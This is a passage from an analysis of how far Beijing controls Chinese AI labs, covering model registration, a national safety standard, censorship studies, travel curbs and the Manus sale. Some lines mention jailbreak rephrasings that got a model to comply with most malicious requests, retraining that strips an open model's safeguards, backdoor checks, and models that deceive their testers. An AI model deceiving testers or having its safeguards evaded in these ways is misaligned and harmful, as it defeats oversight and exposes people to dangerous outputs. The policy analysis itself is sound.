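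Chan gives two causes for this pattern. First, American chip controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to match Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Second, Beijing pays for and promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals and robots. In Chan's account, market pressure and policy push firms in the same direction, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

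A race for efficiency is not necessarily safer either, because a method that halves the computing needed to train a model also lets a lab with the same chips train a more capable one.

### Whether fierce competition means Beijing could not stop it

TAL Education, the tutoring company among Cheng and Lim's 15 champions, competed in a crowded market where firms spent heavily to win pupils. In July 2021 Beijing ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits, and TAL gave up most of its main business within months. Neither the competition nor the ministry's favour protected it. The episode is evidence of Beijing's power over private firms, but we can infer little from it about Beijing's will to restrain AI labs, because Beijing wants more AI, whereas it wanted less tutoring.

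Competition can therefore explain why the labs hurry even if someone could make them stop, and Lin does not claim that nobody could. He thinks founders have learned from the Ant Group and Manus cases that a period of freedom is followed by government direction. Another of his examples is that the state AI fund was expected to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but it did not end up doing so.

He does offer one argument that Beijing's control is weak in practice. Beijing has spent years trying, with limited success, to undo the overcapacity that competition produced in batteries, solar panels and electric cars. But those industries have factories across many provinces, and each provincial government wants to keep its own. Only a dozen or so labs train China's most advanced models, and they need scarce chips and staff, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit.

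The commercial view is therefore useful for judging the prospects for restraint only if it also explains why a government able to impose a common limit would choose not to. One plausible explanation, from the platform model, is that Beijing benefits from the competition. The view also needs evidence about particular decisions, such as a lab cutting short its safety testing because a rival was about to release a model.

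## The view that Beijing holds a veto and uses it for its own ends

A third group of observers thinks that Beijing can stop almost anything a lab does, but rarely tells labs what to build and steps in only when the Party's own interests call for it. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, wrote of the draft export controls that Beijing was not shutting off the flow of models abroad but "is making clear that it can".

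This view explains the Manus case better than the other two do. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and officials did not stop it. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* explains that Chinese start-ups often use offshore structures to reach foreign capital. Officials objected only after Meta became involved. On 27 April 2026, according to Trivium China, the NDRC ordered the parties to unwind the sale. It used a security review that China had rarely applied before, as Tao (2026) noted in *No more middle ground*. It is hard to explain why officials let Manus leave if Beijing runs the industry to a plan, or why they undid the sale if Beijing only enforces the rules of a market.

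The view needs a definite account of the Party's interests, because otherwise anything officials did or failed to do would confirm it. In *Agility Over Stability*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2022) says the leadership's legitimacy rests on economic growth, social stability and nationalism. A successful lab serves growth and nationalism. We should expect officials to act when a lab endangers stability, or when a national asset seems about to fall into American hands. The list does not let us predict what they will do when growth and stability conflict.

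### A cycle of confidence and control

A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, tries to predict when Beijing will tighten control over AI. It mainly argues that leaders loosen policy when they feel technologically behind, because they want AI to bring growth, and reassert control when they feel strong. It also argues that a crackdown is more likely when the economy is booming and can absorb the damage. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

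In the first period, from 2017 to early 2020, leaders thought China was catching up and regulated little. The science ministry led AI policy, and the CAC was marginal. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

The second period ran from 2020 to late 2022. Chinese firms such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The CAC took charge, wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and joined a wider campaign against technology companies.

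The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. American chip controls had begun the month before, growth for the year fell to 3.1%, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. In April 2023 the CAC still followed its old habits and proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied in private. The final rules in July were much softer. The NDRC, which is responsible for economic growth, signed them second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

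The fourth period began with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. Confidence returned but the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. The two influences conflicted for the first time since 2017. The Carnegie researchers saw early signs of tightening, such as new labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek, but did not claim to know which influence would prevail.

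The pattern is plausible, but it rests on three turning points, and much else changed at each one. In 2020 and 2021 Xi was also campaigning against inequality, enforcing strict Covid controls and preparing for the Party's hundredth anniversary. The evidence that leaders felt confident is mostly evidence that companies were doing well. The harshest measures of the second period fell on payments, shopping and ride-hailing firms, so they may be weak evidence of how leaders judged China's AI.

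### Whether 2026 fits the pattern

Officials tightened control over AI in 2026, as Chinese models closed in on American ones. In April, the NDRC issued its order on Manus, and the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on companion chatbots, which a University of Cologne blog calls the first national regulation of its kind. The draft export controls followed in October.

The economy was not booming. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), investment in fixed assets fell by 3.8% in 2025 and rose by 1.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and growth beat expectations partly because statisticians revised the 2025 figures downwards. So leaders may now care more about technology than about growth. But the controls they chose did little to slow growth at home, since a factory in Guangdong can keep using Qwen even if exporting its weights becomes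 harder. Officials may therefore have avoided the choice predicted in the Carnegie Endowment paper.

The motive for the July talks on restricting advanced models fits the Carnegie pattern less well. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and that worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the push to protect Chinese technology. That sounds more like fear than confidence, and fear should loosen policy if the pattern holds.

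In late November, Washington said that data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, which provides a cleaner test. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, called the mood "worried" in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If leaders now feel weaker, the pattern implies that MOFCOM's final export controls will be milder than its draft. If the ministry keeps or toughens the draft, rivalry with the United States explains the measures better than confidence does.

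### Why officials wait and then overreact

Carnegie's account covers when the swings happen, and Zhang's helps explain why they are so wide. The top leaders have enormous power, but they are generalists with little time, so they leave most decisions to specialised regulators, who owe their careers to the people above them. When leaders call for innovation, it is much safer for an official to do nothing than to punish a successful technology company. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, made officials even more wary of acting on their own initiative.

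Companies take advantage of this caution by lobbying the leadership, giving politically connected people a stake in the business and playing one agency off against another. Public complaints might alert the leaders, but censorship muffles them. As a result, leaders often hear of a problem only when it is already a crisis.

They then mobilise the whole bureaucracy, and the career incentives that had made officials cautious now make them zealous. Rival agencies see a chance to expand their authority, and companies rarely challenge them in court, so regulators easily go too far. Zhang also applies the theory to Covid-19, when officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the central government imposed drastic lockdowns.

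### The campaign against technology companies

Zhang's main example is the campaign of 2020 to 2022. In an interview with Project Syndicate, published in The Strategist as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she said that the antitrust authorities had let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies for over a decade with little scrutiny. Ant Group called itself a technology company and so avoided much of the regulation that applies to banks.

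Jack Ma's speech in October 2020 attacked the regulators' legitimacy, and in Zhang's account they could no longer keep the problem to themselves. They reported it to the leadership, which cancelled Ant's share listing 48 hours before trading was due to start in what would have been the world's largest listing. On this reading, the speech set off the crackdown, but the problems behind it had been building for years.

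Other agencies followed. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and Alibaba thanked the regulator. That October the regulator also fined the food-delivery company Meituan, bringing the total for the two to $3.3 billion. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and a month later the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

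Leaders had signalled what they wanted in broad phrases. An official meeting summary, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, called for preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". Each agency has to work out which companies a phrase like that covers, and an ambitious agency will read it broadly.

The campaign cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value, according to the Project Syndicate interviewer who questioned Zhang in The Strategist. Zhang thought it had achieved little, because it scared off investors and left the biggest firms more entrenched. It did move money towards "hard tech", such as chips, and give the state golden shares in the big firms' subsidiaries. Zhang observed in 2022 that firms were changing their business plans to suit the leadership's agenda. If companies fear a veto enough, they begin to act as though the state were directing them, and this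 is the strongest argument in this case for the view that the race is state-directed. But nobody has shown that officials used the campaign to order a particular product.

Regulators retreated as the economy slumped. They let Didi sign up new users again in January 2023, and that July they closed their case against Ant with a fine of about 7 billion yuan (just under $1 billion). In February 2025 Xi received leading entrepreneurs, including Ma. The South China Morning Post described the "charm offensive" that followed, in which senior officials praised online platforms as a source of jobs and spending. The friendlier approach did not last long either. Since October 2025 officials have been testing a list of 49 banned practices on platforms that serve hotels and restaurants, according to Caixin Global (2026), this time to curb destructive competition.

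### Leniency as a competitive advantage

The rules on AI itself look strict on paper, but Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that they mostly help the industry. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that laws have expressive power, which means they change behaviour by signalling what others expect, even without enforcement. In her view, the 2023 rules on generative AI gave the Chinese public little protection but signalled to investors, local governments and courts that Beijing wanted AI to grow.

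Officials approved chatbots from eleven firms within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, and had approved more than 40 models and applications by January 2024. When Zhang wrote, nobody had used the new AI laws to hold a Chinese firm liable for harm. In November 2023 a Beijing court granted copyright in an image a user had made with an AI tool, and the judge said this would encourage people to use the technology. European firms, by comparison, faced a law with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, and American firms faced lawsuits from authors and artists. Zhang concluded that leniency could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage.

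She gives several reasons for this leniency. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own interests. American chip controls made officials less willing to burden firms that were already short of hardware. And job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy had not yet threatened political stability.

It is less clear that the advantage was deliberate. The CAC's first draft was severe, and the agency softened it only after scholars and companies protested, which suggests bargaining more than a plan. Zhang's earlier theory also predicts lenient rules without any strategy, because cautious regulators avoid hurting a favoured industry. If inertia explains the leniency, leaders may not know what risks the labs are running, and could crack down abruptly when they find out. If the leniency is strategic, they have already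 weighed and accepted some of those risks, and a warning about them would have less effect.

### What the view predicts about restraint

The view predicts fast and severe action against dangers that leaders recognise as threats to the Party. If a chatbot helped people organise protests across several cities, officials would probably shut it down within days. If a lab's model broke into a ministry's computers, they might treat the lab much as they treated Didi.

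Beijing's response would probably be weak where the danger is diffuse or distant. If several labs shorten their safety tests a little with each release, or a model in development begins to deceive its testers, there may be no protest and no visible harm. Engineers who notice have little reason to tell the regulator, which has little reason to tell the leadership. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so most of this work falls outside them. Zhang warns that a late response can make a problem very difficult or costly to reverse. The government was able to cancel Ant's listing before the harm was done, but it cannot recall model weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

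According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Xi told a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks. This counts against the prediction because, if officials take their cues from the top, as Zhang says, the remark gives regulators some cover to act before a crisis. The NDRC's plan to build security into development may be an early result.

Beijing's control over its labs can also be read hopefully, because it means the government can keep a promise to stop them. If Xi agreed with an American president to limit the size of training runs, no Chinese lab could delay the limit in court. Alibaba thanked regulators for fining it, which suggests a lab would accept the limit without public protest.

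But the lack of independent courts also means that nobody in China could hold Xi to the agreement. A quiet exemption for one favoured lab might never come to light. Even if the leaders were sincere, they would depend on reports from regulators and city governments that have reasons to hide violations. Xi's power to enforce an agreement also doesn't mean he would want to make one. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that fear of a rival's lead weakens regulation in both the United States and China. He thinks this fear is a poor guide because the performance gap between the two countries' systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country gains very little lead by giving up safeguards.

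Foreign inspectors would help address exemptions and bad reporting, because they would see the labs for themselves. They could not prevent a retreat like the one in 2023, when regulators had been punishing companies but eased off because the economy needed them.

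## What registration and content rules require of a lab

Whether the CAC's power to keep chatbots off the market could slow AI depends on how early in a model's development it applies. Officials who can inspect and limit training runs have much of what they would need to hold the labs to a common pace. But if they see only finished products, a lab can train a dangerous model and use it in-house without registering it. The rules apply mostly to finished products, although a 2025 national standard also governs what goes into the training data.

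### From a trained model to a public chatbot

A Chinese lab that wants to offer a general-purpose model to the public as a chatbot starts with algorithm registration, which dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Sheehan traced those rules to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Party's hold on what people read. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists the algorithms covered as those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions. Registration is compulsory only if the service can sway public opinion or, in the official phrase, has "social mobilization capabilities".

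Within ten working days of starting a service, the lab must fill in an online form with its name, the type of algorithm, the form and field of the service, a self-assessment and the text that the CAC will publish. Setting the deadline after launch suggests that the drafters intended a simple notification. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the duty to firms that supply the technology to others. Baidu therefore has one filing for the consumer version of its ERNIE model and another for the version it sells to businesses.

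In practice, the CAC requires generative-AI registration in addition to the algorithm filing set out in the 2022 rules, and the new procedure is much harder. Chinese lawyers therefore talk of a "dual registration system". The text of the 2023 measures on generative AI seems to add nothing to the earlier requirements, since Article 17 obliges providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reconstructs the new procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Bit Wise is a pseudonym, the lawyers contradicted one another on several points, and they all said that the practice kept changing.

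For this registration, the Hangzhou lab sends the CAC a report on its safety tests, its user agreement, the instructions its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also creates accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do this questioning. If the testers dislike the answers, the lab adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Once they are satisfied, the provincial branch announces the registration and the central CAC adds it to a national list. The lawyers disagreed about whether every provincial branch runs its own tests or some only forward the papers to Beijing.

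No lab formally fails registration, since it can always change the model and try again, but this can go on for a long time. The government publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot tell how many models officials have delayed. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had registered. Officials had not necessarily blocked the rest, because research institutions had built 60 of them and may never have planned to put them online.

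Scholars have disagreed about whether to call registration a licence. Zhang, writing in early 2024, reported lawyers' observation that many firms only had to file their security assessments. Sheehan concluded that regulators treated registration as a licence, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's conclusion. If officials can refuse a filing until the lab changes its product, the lab needs their permission.

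In February 2026 officials in the city of Beijing said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still a long delay for a lab whose rivals release new models several times a year, and it gives the lab a reason to launch abroad first. The same officials boasted that 216 large models had completed registration in their city, more than anywhere else in the country. They may be as lenient towards local labs as Wuhan's officials were towards Baidu.

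After launch, the lab must employ people to monitor the service, screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter banned material, answer complaints and test the model again after any important update. Bit Wise found that officials also keep in touch with the provider, much as they do with ordinary websites.

### Which models need no registration

The 2023 measures exempt research and development as well as internal use, though officials made this explicit only in the final text, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The Hangzhou lab can therefore train a model ten times larger than its last one and use it to write the lab's own code without registering anything.

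It is less clear whether the rules cover products sold to businesses. A tool that a factory uses to draft maintenance reports does not obviously serve the public, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials read "public-facing" broadly and sometimes include products meant only for companies. A model offered to outside developers through an API generally counts as public. A firm that builds an app on another developer's registered model only has to register the app with the local cyberspace regulator.

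The measures do not exempt open-weight models. Asia Society criticised them for failing to distinguish a lab that publishes its weights from one that sells access through an API, and warned that registration could be too heavy a burden for volunteers and students. A lab that only uploads weights to a foreign website is probably not offering a service to the Chinese public, though no rule settles the point. If a company in Chengdu uses those weights to build a public chatbot, the chatbot needs registration. Officials can therefore control who offers an open model inside China, but the procedure gives them little control over its publication.

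Most tools go through only the lighter procedure. In April 2025 the older register held 3,234 records and the stricter generative-AI register held 505, according to Trivium China. The generative-AI register has since grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which relies on the regulator's figures, reports 748 services by the end of 2025 and another 435 apps built on registered models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 apps for January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more services and 49 more apps for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April.

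Registration has recently expanded to cover AI services that run directly on phones. On 15 July the CAC announced that seven such services had completed registration, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. Apple and Samsung were among the providers, so registration also gives officials leverage over foreign companies that want Chinese customers.

### The safety test

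Labs prepare for registration using a national standard, GB/T 45654, whose full title begins *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect in November 2025 and replaced a technical document from early 2024. The standard covers *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security. About 40 organisations drafted it, including a research institute of the police ministry, several universities, and labs that use the standard themselves, such as Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

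The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or spreading violence, pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are badly wrong answers and useless answers in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

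A lab builds several sets of test material from this list. It needs at least 2,000 questions to check whether the model's answers contain any of the risks, with at least 50 for each of the political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. It needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords to filter data and conversations. The lab updates the keywords every week and the questions every month.

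The table shows how the Hangzhou lab might fare. The results are invented, and the thresholds come from the standard.

| Check | Smallest sample | Requirement | Lab's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web forum as a source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | 4.5% | Lab may use it |
| A video site as a source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% | 6.5% | Lab must drop it |
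| Filtered training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 3,868 of 4,000 (96.7%) | Pass |
| Filtered training text, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 98.3% | Pass |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | Pass |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | Pass |
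| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 282 of 300 (94%) | Fail |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 12 of 300 (4%) | Pass |

The lab needs 285 refusals on the 300 questions the model should refuse, and it gets 282. Under the standard's reference method, missing one threshold is enough to make the model's output non-compliant, so the lab trains the model to refuse more readily. On the next attempt the model refuses 291, but it also refuses 21 of the harmless questions, or 7%, and fails the threshold for those.

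A chatbot must answer some questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so one that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. It must decline to write a pamphlet against the Party but still explain how the National People's Congress works, in words that officials accept.

A model that would refuse exactly 95% of all such questions has more than a 40% chance of falling short on a random sample of 300. At 97%, the chance is about one in fifty. A lab that wants to avoid another round will therefore aim well above the stated figure.

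The 5% cap on a data source and the 90% rate for answers are requirements in the standard's main text, while the refusal rates, the sizes of the question banks and the 96% and 98% figures for filtered data are in an appendix marked "for reference". The GB/T label means the whole standard is recommended, not compulsory. But it is meant to support the registration process, so a lab that ignores it risks trouble when it registers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University institute that published the English translation, called it "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are when competition is fierce and models change so fast.

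Parts of the standard do apply to development. A lab must check each data source before and after collecting from it, filter everything it trains on, keep records of where the data came from, and train its labellers. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality and regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Officials therefore have a say in how a lab trains any model it plans to offer the public.

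The rules give the state a say over a model's content but hardly any over its capabilities. None of the 31 risks on the list is that a model could break into computer networks, help design a pathogen, deceive its testers or act outside its developers' control. The list does cover some dangerous answers, since instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering health. But the test examines the model's answers, so a model that could plan a cyberattack but refuses to would pass as easily as one that couldn't.

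### Campaigns, removals and fines

The CAC enforces these rules through intermittent campaigns. In the first phase of an earlier campaign against AI misuse, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. TechNode (2025) reported that officials in Shanghai had targeted six kinds of violation, including unregistered AI services and tools that "undress" people in photographs, and had taken down about 2,700 AI agents. An operation against unlabelled AI content led to penalties for 13,421 accounts, according to TechNode (2026).

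A larger campaign began on 30 April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) listed disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade "digital swill" among the campaign's targets. Officials also said they would check whether large models had registered, how their makers reviewed safety and whether their training data was secure. By early July they had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, six million posts and 26,000 accounts, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026).

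They also took down nine open-source datasets, far fewer than the six million posts, but removing training data affects every lab that might have used it. The official summary does not explain what was wrong with the datasets.

The second phase turned to false information, violence, impersonation and harm to children. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident summary generated by AI, reports that officials removed 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals don't show how much officials missed. Nearly all of the removals concerned people who misused AI or small firms that skipped the paperwork.

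In July, according to Merits & Tree, the CAC praised four leading labs: Alibaba for better keyword blocking, Z.ai for a model that reviews images as well as text, MiniMax for stopping users who tried to write viruses or phishing software, and DeepSeek for checks that spot anomalies in its data. Huawei had begun checking that AI apps in its app store were registered. MiniMax's measure comes closest to limiting dangerous capabilities, but it restricts users without making the model less capable.

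Officials sometimes criticise the leading labs by name. In May 2025 a state cybersecurity centre reported that 35 apps, including the chatbots of Z.ai and Moonshot, had collected personal data they had no right to, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The criticism did not visibly slow either company, and Moonshot released its much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026.

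The 2023 measures set no fines, so officials rely on other statutes, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the largest fine for a company that fails to stop banned content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision. Even the largest fine would be tiny next to the $15 billion DeepSeek raised in the autumn. The company has more to fear from the CAC's power to suspend a service or stall its registration.

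### How the rules change the models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured one effect of these rules by asking four Chinese and five American models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

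A Chinese model might avoid such subjects because it learned from a censored internet. Pan and Xu also asked their questions in English, where the training text should be more varied, and the Chinese models still held back more than the American ones. They inferred that deliberate adjustment after the main training explains more of the gap than the raw data does. This fits the registration process, in which a lab adjusts its model until the testers accept the answers. The evidence is not proof, because the study could not observe what any lab had done, and some of the models were already old when it was published.

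The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models. When openly malicious requests were worded with a common trick for bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The Center, as an American agency, has an interest in finding fault with a Chinese rival, and it tested only one trick. Even so, DeepSeek had trained its models to be careful about politics and had done much less to make them refuse harmful requests.

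The most likely explanation is that Chinese labs are careful about what officials test, so they might become equally careful about dangerous capabilities if the CAC tested for those. But avoiding a political subject does little more than irritate some users and hardly affects a model's skill at coding or mathematics, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would make a lab fall behind its rivals. The refusal figures are good evidence that Chinese labs follow instructions that do them little harm, but weak evidence of how they would respond to one that made them less competitive.

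Censorship is also easier to remove once a model's weights are public. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions the original avoided. A safety limit built into an open-weight model could be removed the same way.

### What officials learn and what they can stop

The files and test accounts give the CAC a better record of public AI services than most governments have. It knows who runs each chatbot, which words the company blocks and how the model answers hard questions. But none of the five documents that Bit Wise lists would show how much computing power a lab used, what it is training now or what its unreleased models can do. An official could not learn from DeepSeek's registration file whether the company was about to produce a model able to attack a power grid.

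The launch veto also comes after the lab has trained the model and paid for it. Fear of a refusal may be one reason labs filter their training data, but it would lead them to limit capabilities only if they expected the CAC to reject a model for being too powerful. The published thresholds give them no reason to expect that, because no test score gets worse as a model becomes more capable.

To limit development, officials would need to be told about large training runs before they began, test what models can do without safeguards, and cover models that labs use only internally. This would require new staff as well as new rules, because the CAC's testers specialise in content. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency already struggled with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. That change could free staff to examine the most advanced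 labs. In August 2024, however, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, stated a different priority, promising to streamline registration and lower its cost to companies.

A general AI law would be the natural place for wider powers. Scholars at the state-affiliated Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model law under which a new government body would keep a "negative list" of high-risk uses that need a licence, according to Asia Society. On 31 July 2026 the NDRC said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. China's cabinet had planned to send the legislature a draft as early as 2023, and companies have since had time to argue for a mild law. Until a law or a new rule covers internal use, neither registration requires a lab to tell the CAC that it has built a powerful model and is using it to design the next one.

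## Limits on travel, foreign ownership and technology exports

The CAC's rules cover AI models offered to the Chinese public. Since 2025, other officials have restricted where leading AI staff may travel, who may buy a Chinese AI company and which technology may be exported. A government might keep engineers at home to put them to work on its own projects, or only to keep them and their knowledge away from the United States while their employers decide what they do.

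### Who may travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials did not ban such trips outright, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek staff no longer held their own passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state was responsible. DeepSeek had just become famous and had its own reasons to keep its engineers away from foreign recruiters, so the episode is weak evidence of state control.

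The Chinese state has long restricted travel by its people. State-owned companies hold their senior executives' passports, and prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists also face limits. Some AI engineers at private companies had to report foreign trips but did not always need permission first.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had gone further and now required some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Nobody outside the government seemed to know how many people were affected.

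Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time.

Both Bloomberg reports relied on people who asked for anonymity, and the industry ministry did not respond to either. The two reports may share sources, so the September report does not independently confirm the one in May. The Wall Street Journal and The Information had separately reported milder measures a year earlier, which makes a gradual tightening plausible.

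New exit rules, State Council Order No. 841, put part of this power in writing when they took effect on 15 September. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) explains that officials can now stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger national, industrial or technological security. The order sets no maximum length for a ban, and the person may get no warning.

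MOFCOM and other central bodies make the decision, and immigration officers enforce it. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) concludes that officials may not use the order against someone merely because of their job or employer.

If that reading is right, the order cannot be the legal basis for the list that Bloomberg described, because officials put people on that list for their importance, not for wrongdoing. The list must then rest on some other power or on state guidance. If an agency refused an engineer's trip, the engineer would have no published rule to cite against the decision.

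Bloomberg noted that the curbs may make it harder for the labs to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may decide to go abroad earlier in their careers. Those who expect to be put on the list later have a reason to leave before then.

The curbs keep people in China, but nothing in the reports suggests that an engineer on the list needs permission to leave DeepSeek for ByteDance or to change research topics. They also affect the prospects for restraint, because a founder who needs approval to attend a meeting in London can hardly negotiate a private understanding with an American lab without officials knowing.

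### The sale of Manus

Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for about $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal before a security review by the National Development and Reform Commission undid it, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times.

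By then Manus was a Singapore company and its buyer was American, so it is not obvious how an order from Beijing could bind either. But the two co-founders were within Beijing's reach. If the Financial Times was right, an exit ban gives officials leverage over a company that has already left the country, as long as some of its key people are still in China.

Officials then turned to other companies that might do the same. Reuters reported, in the July article carried by The Straits Times, that they had investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws. In early June the authorities also tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

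Since October, companies have also had to register with MOFCOM before a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of certain technology in China. ChinaTalk thinks this turns the Manus case into a general rule, and expects that a similar sale would in future need an export licence even if the company moved abroad first. That may be a little too strong, because the duty concerns technology in China. A firm that had moved all its technology out years earlier could argue that it had nothing left to register, but moving the technology out would itself count as an export if the technology was on the list.

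The state got its way over Manus even after the parties had signed a contract, but the dispute was about ownership. Reporters have not described any order about what Manus should build next, or any attempt to move its engineers to a Chinese company of the government's choice. A government that was directing the industry might well have tried such measures.

### From the July talks to the October draft

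The talks MOFCOM led in the summer of 2026 could have produced a much more restrictive draft than they did. According to the Reuters article, officials and companies discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, open or closed, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had raised the idea of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

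Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Under the proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only file a form, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Labs could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only inside China. A lab would have had to think hard about whether to build a model it might never be able to publish.

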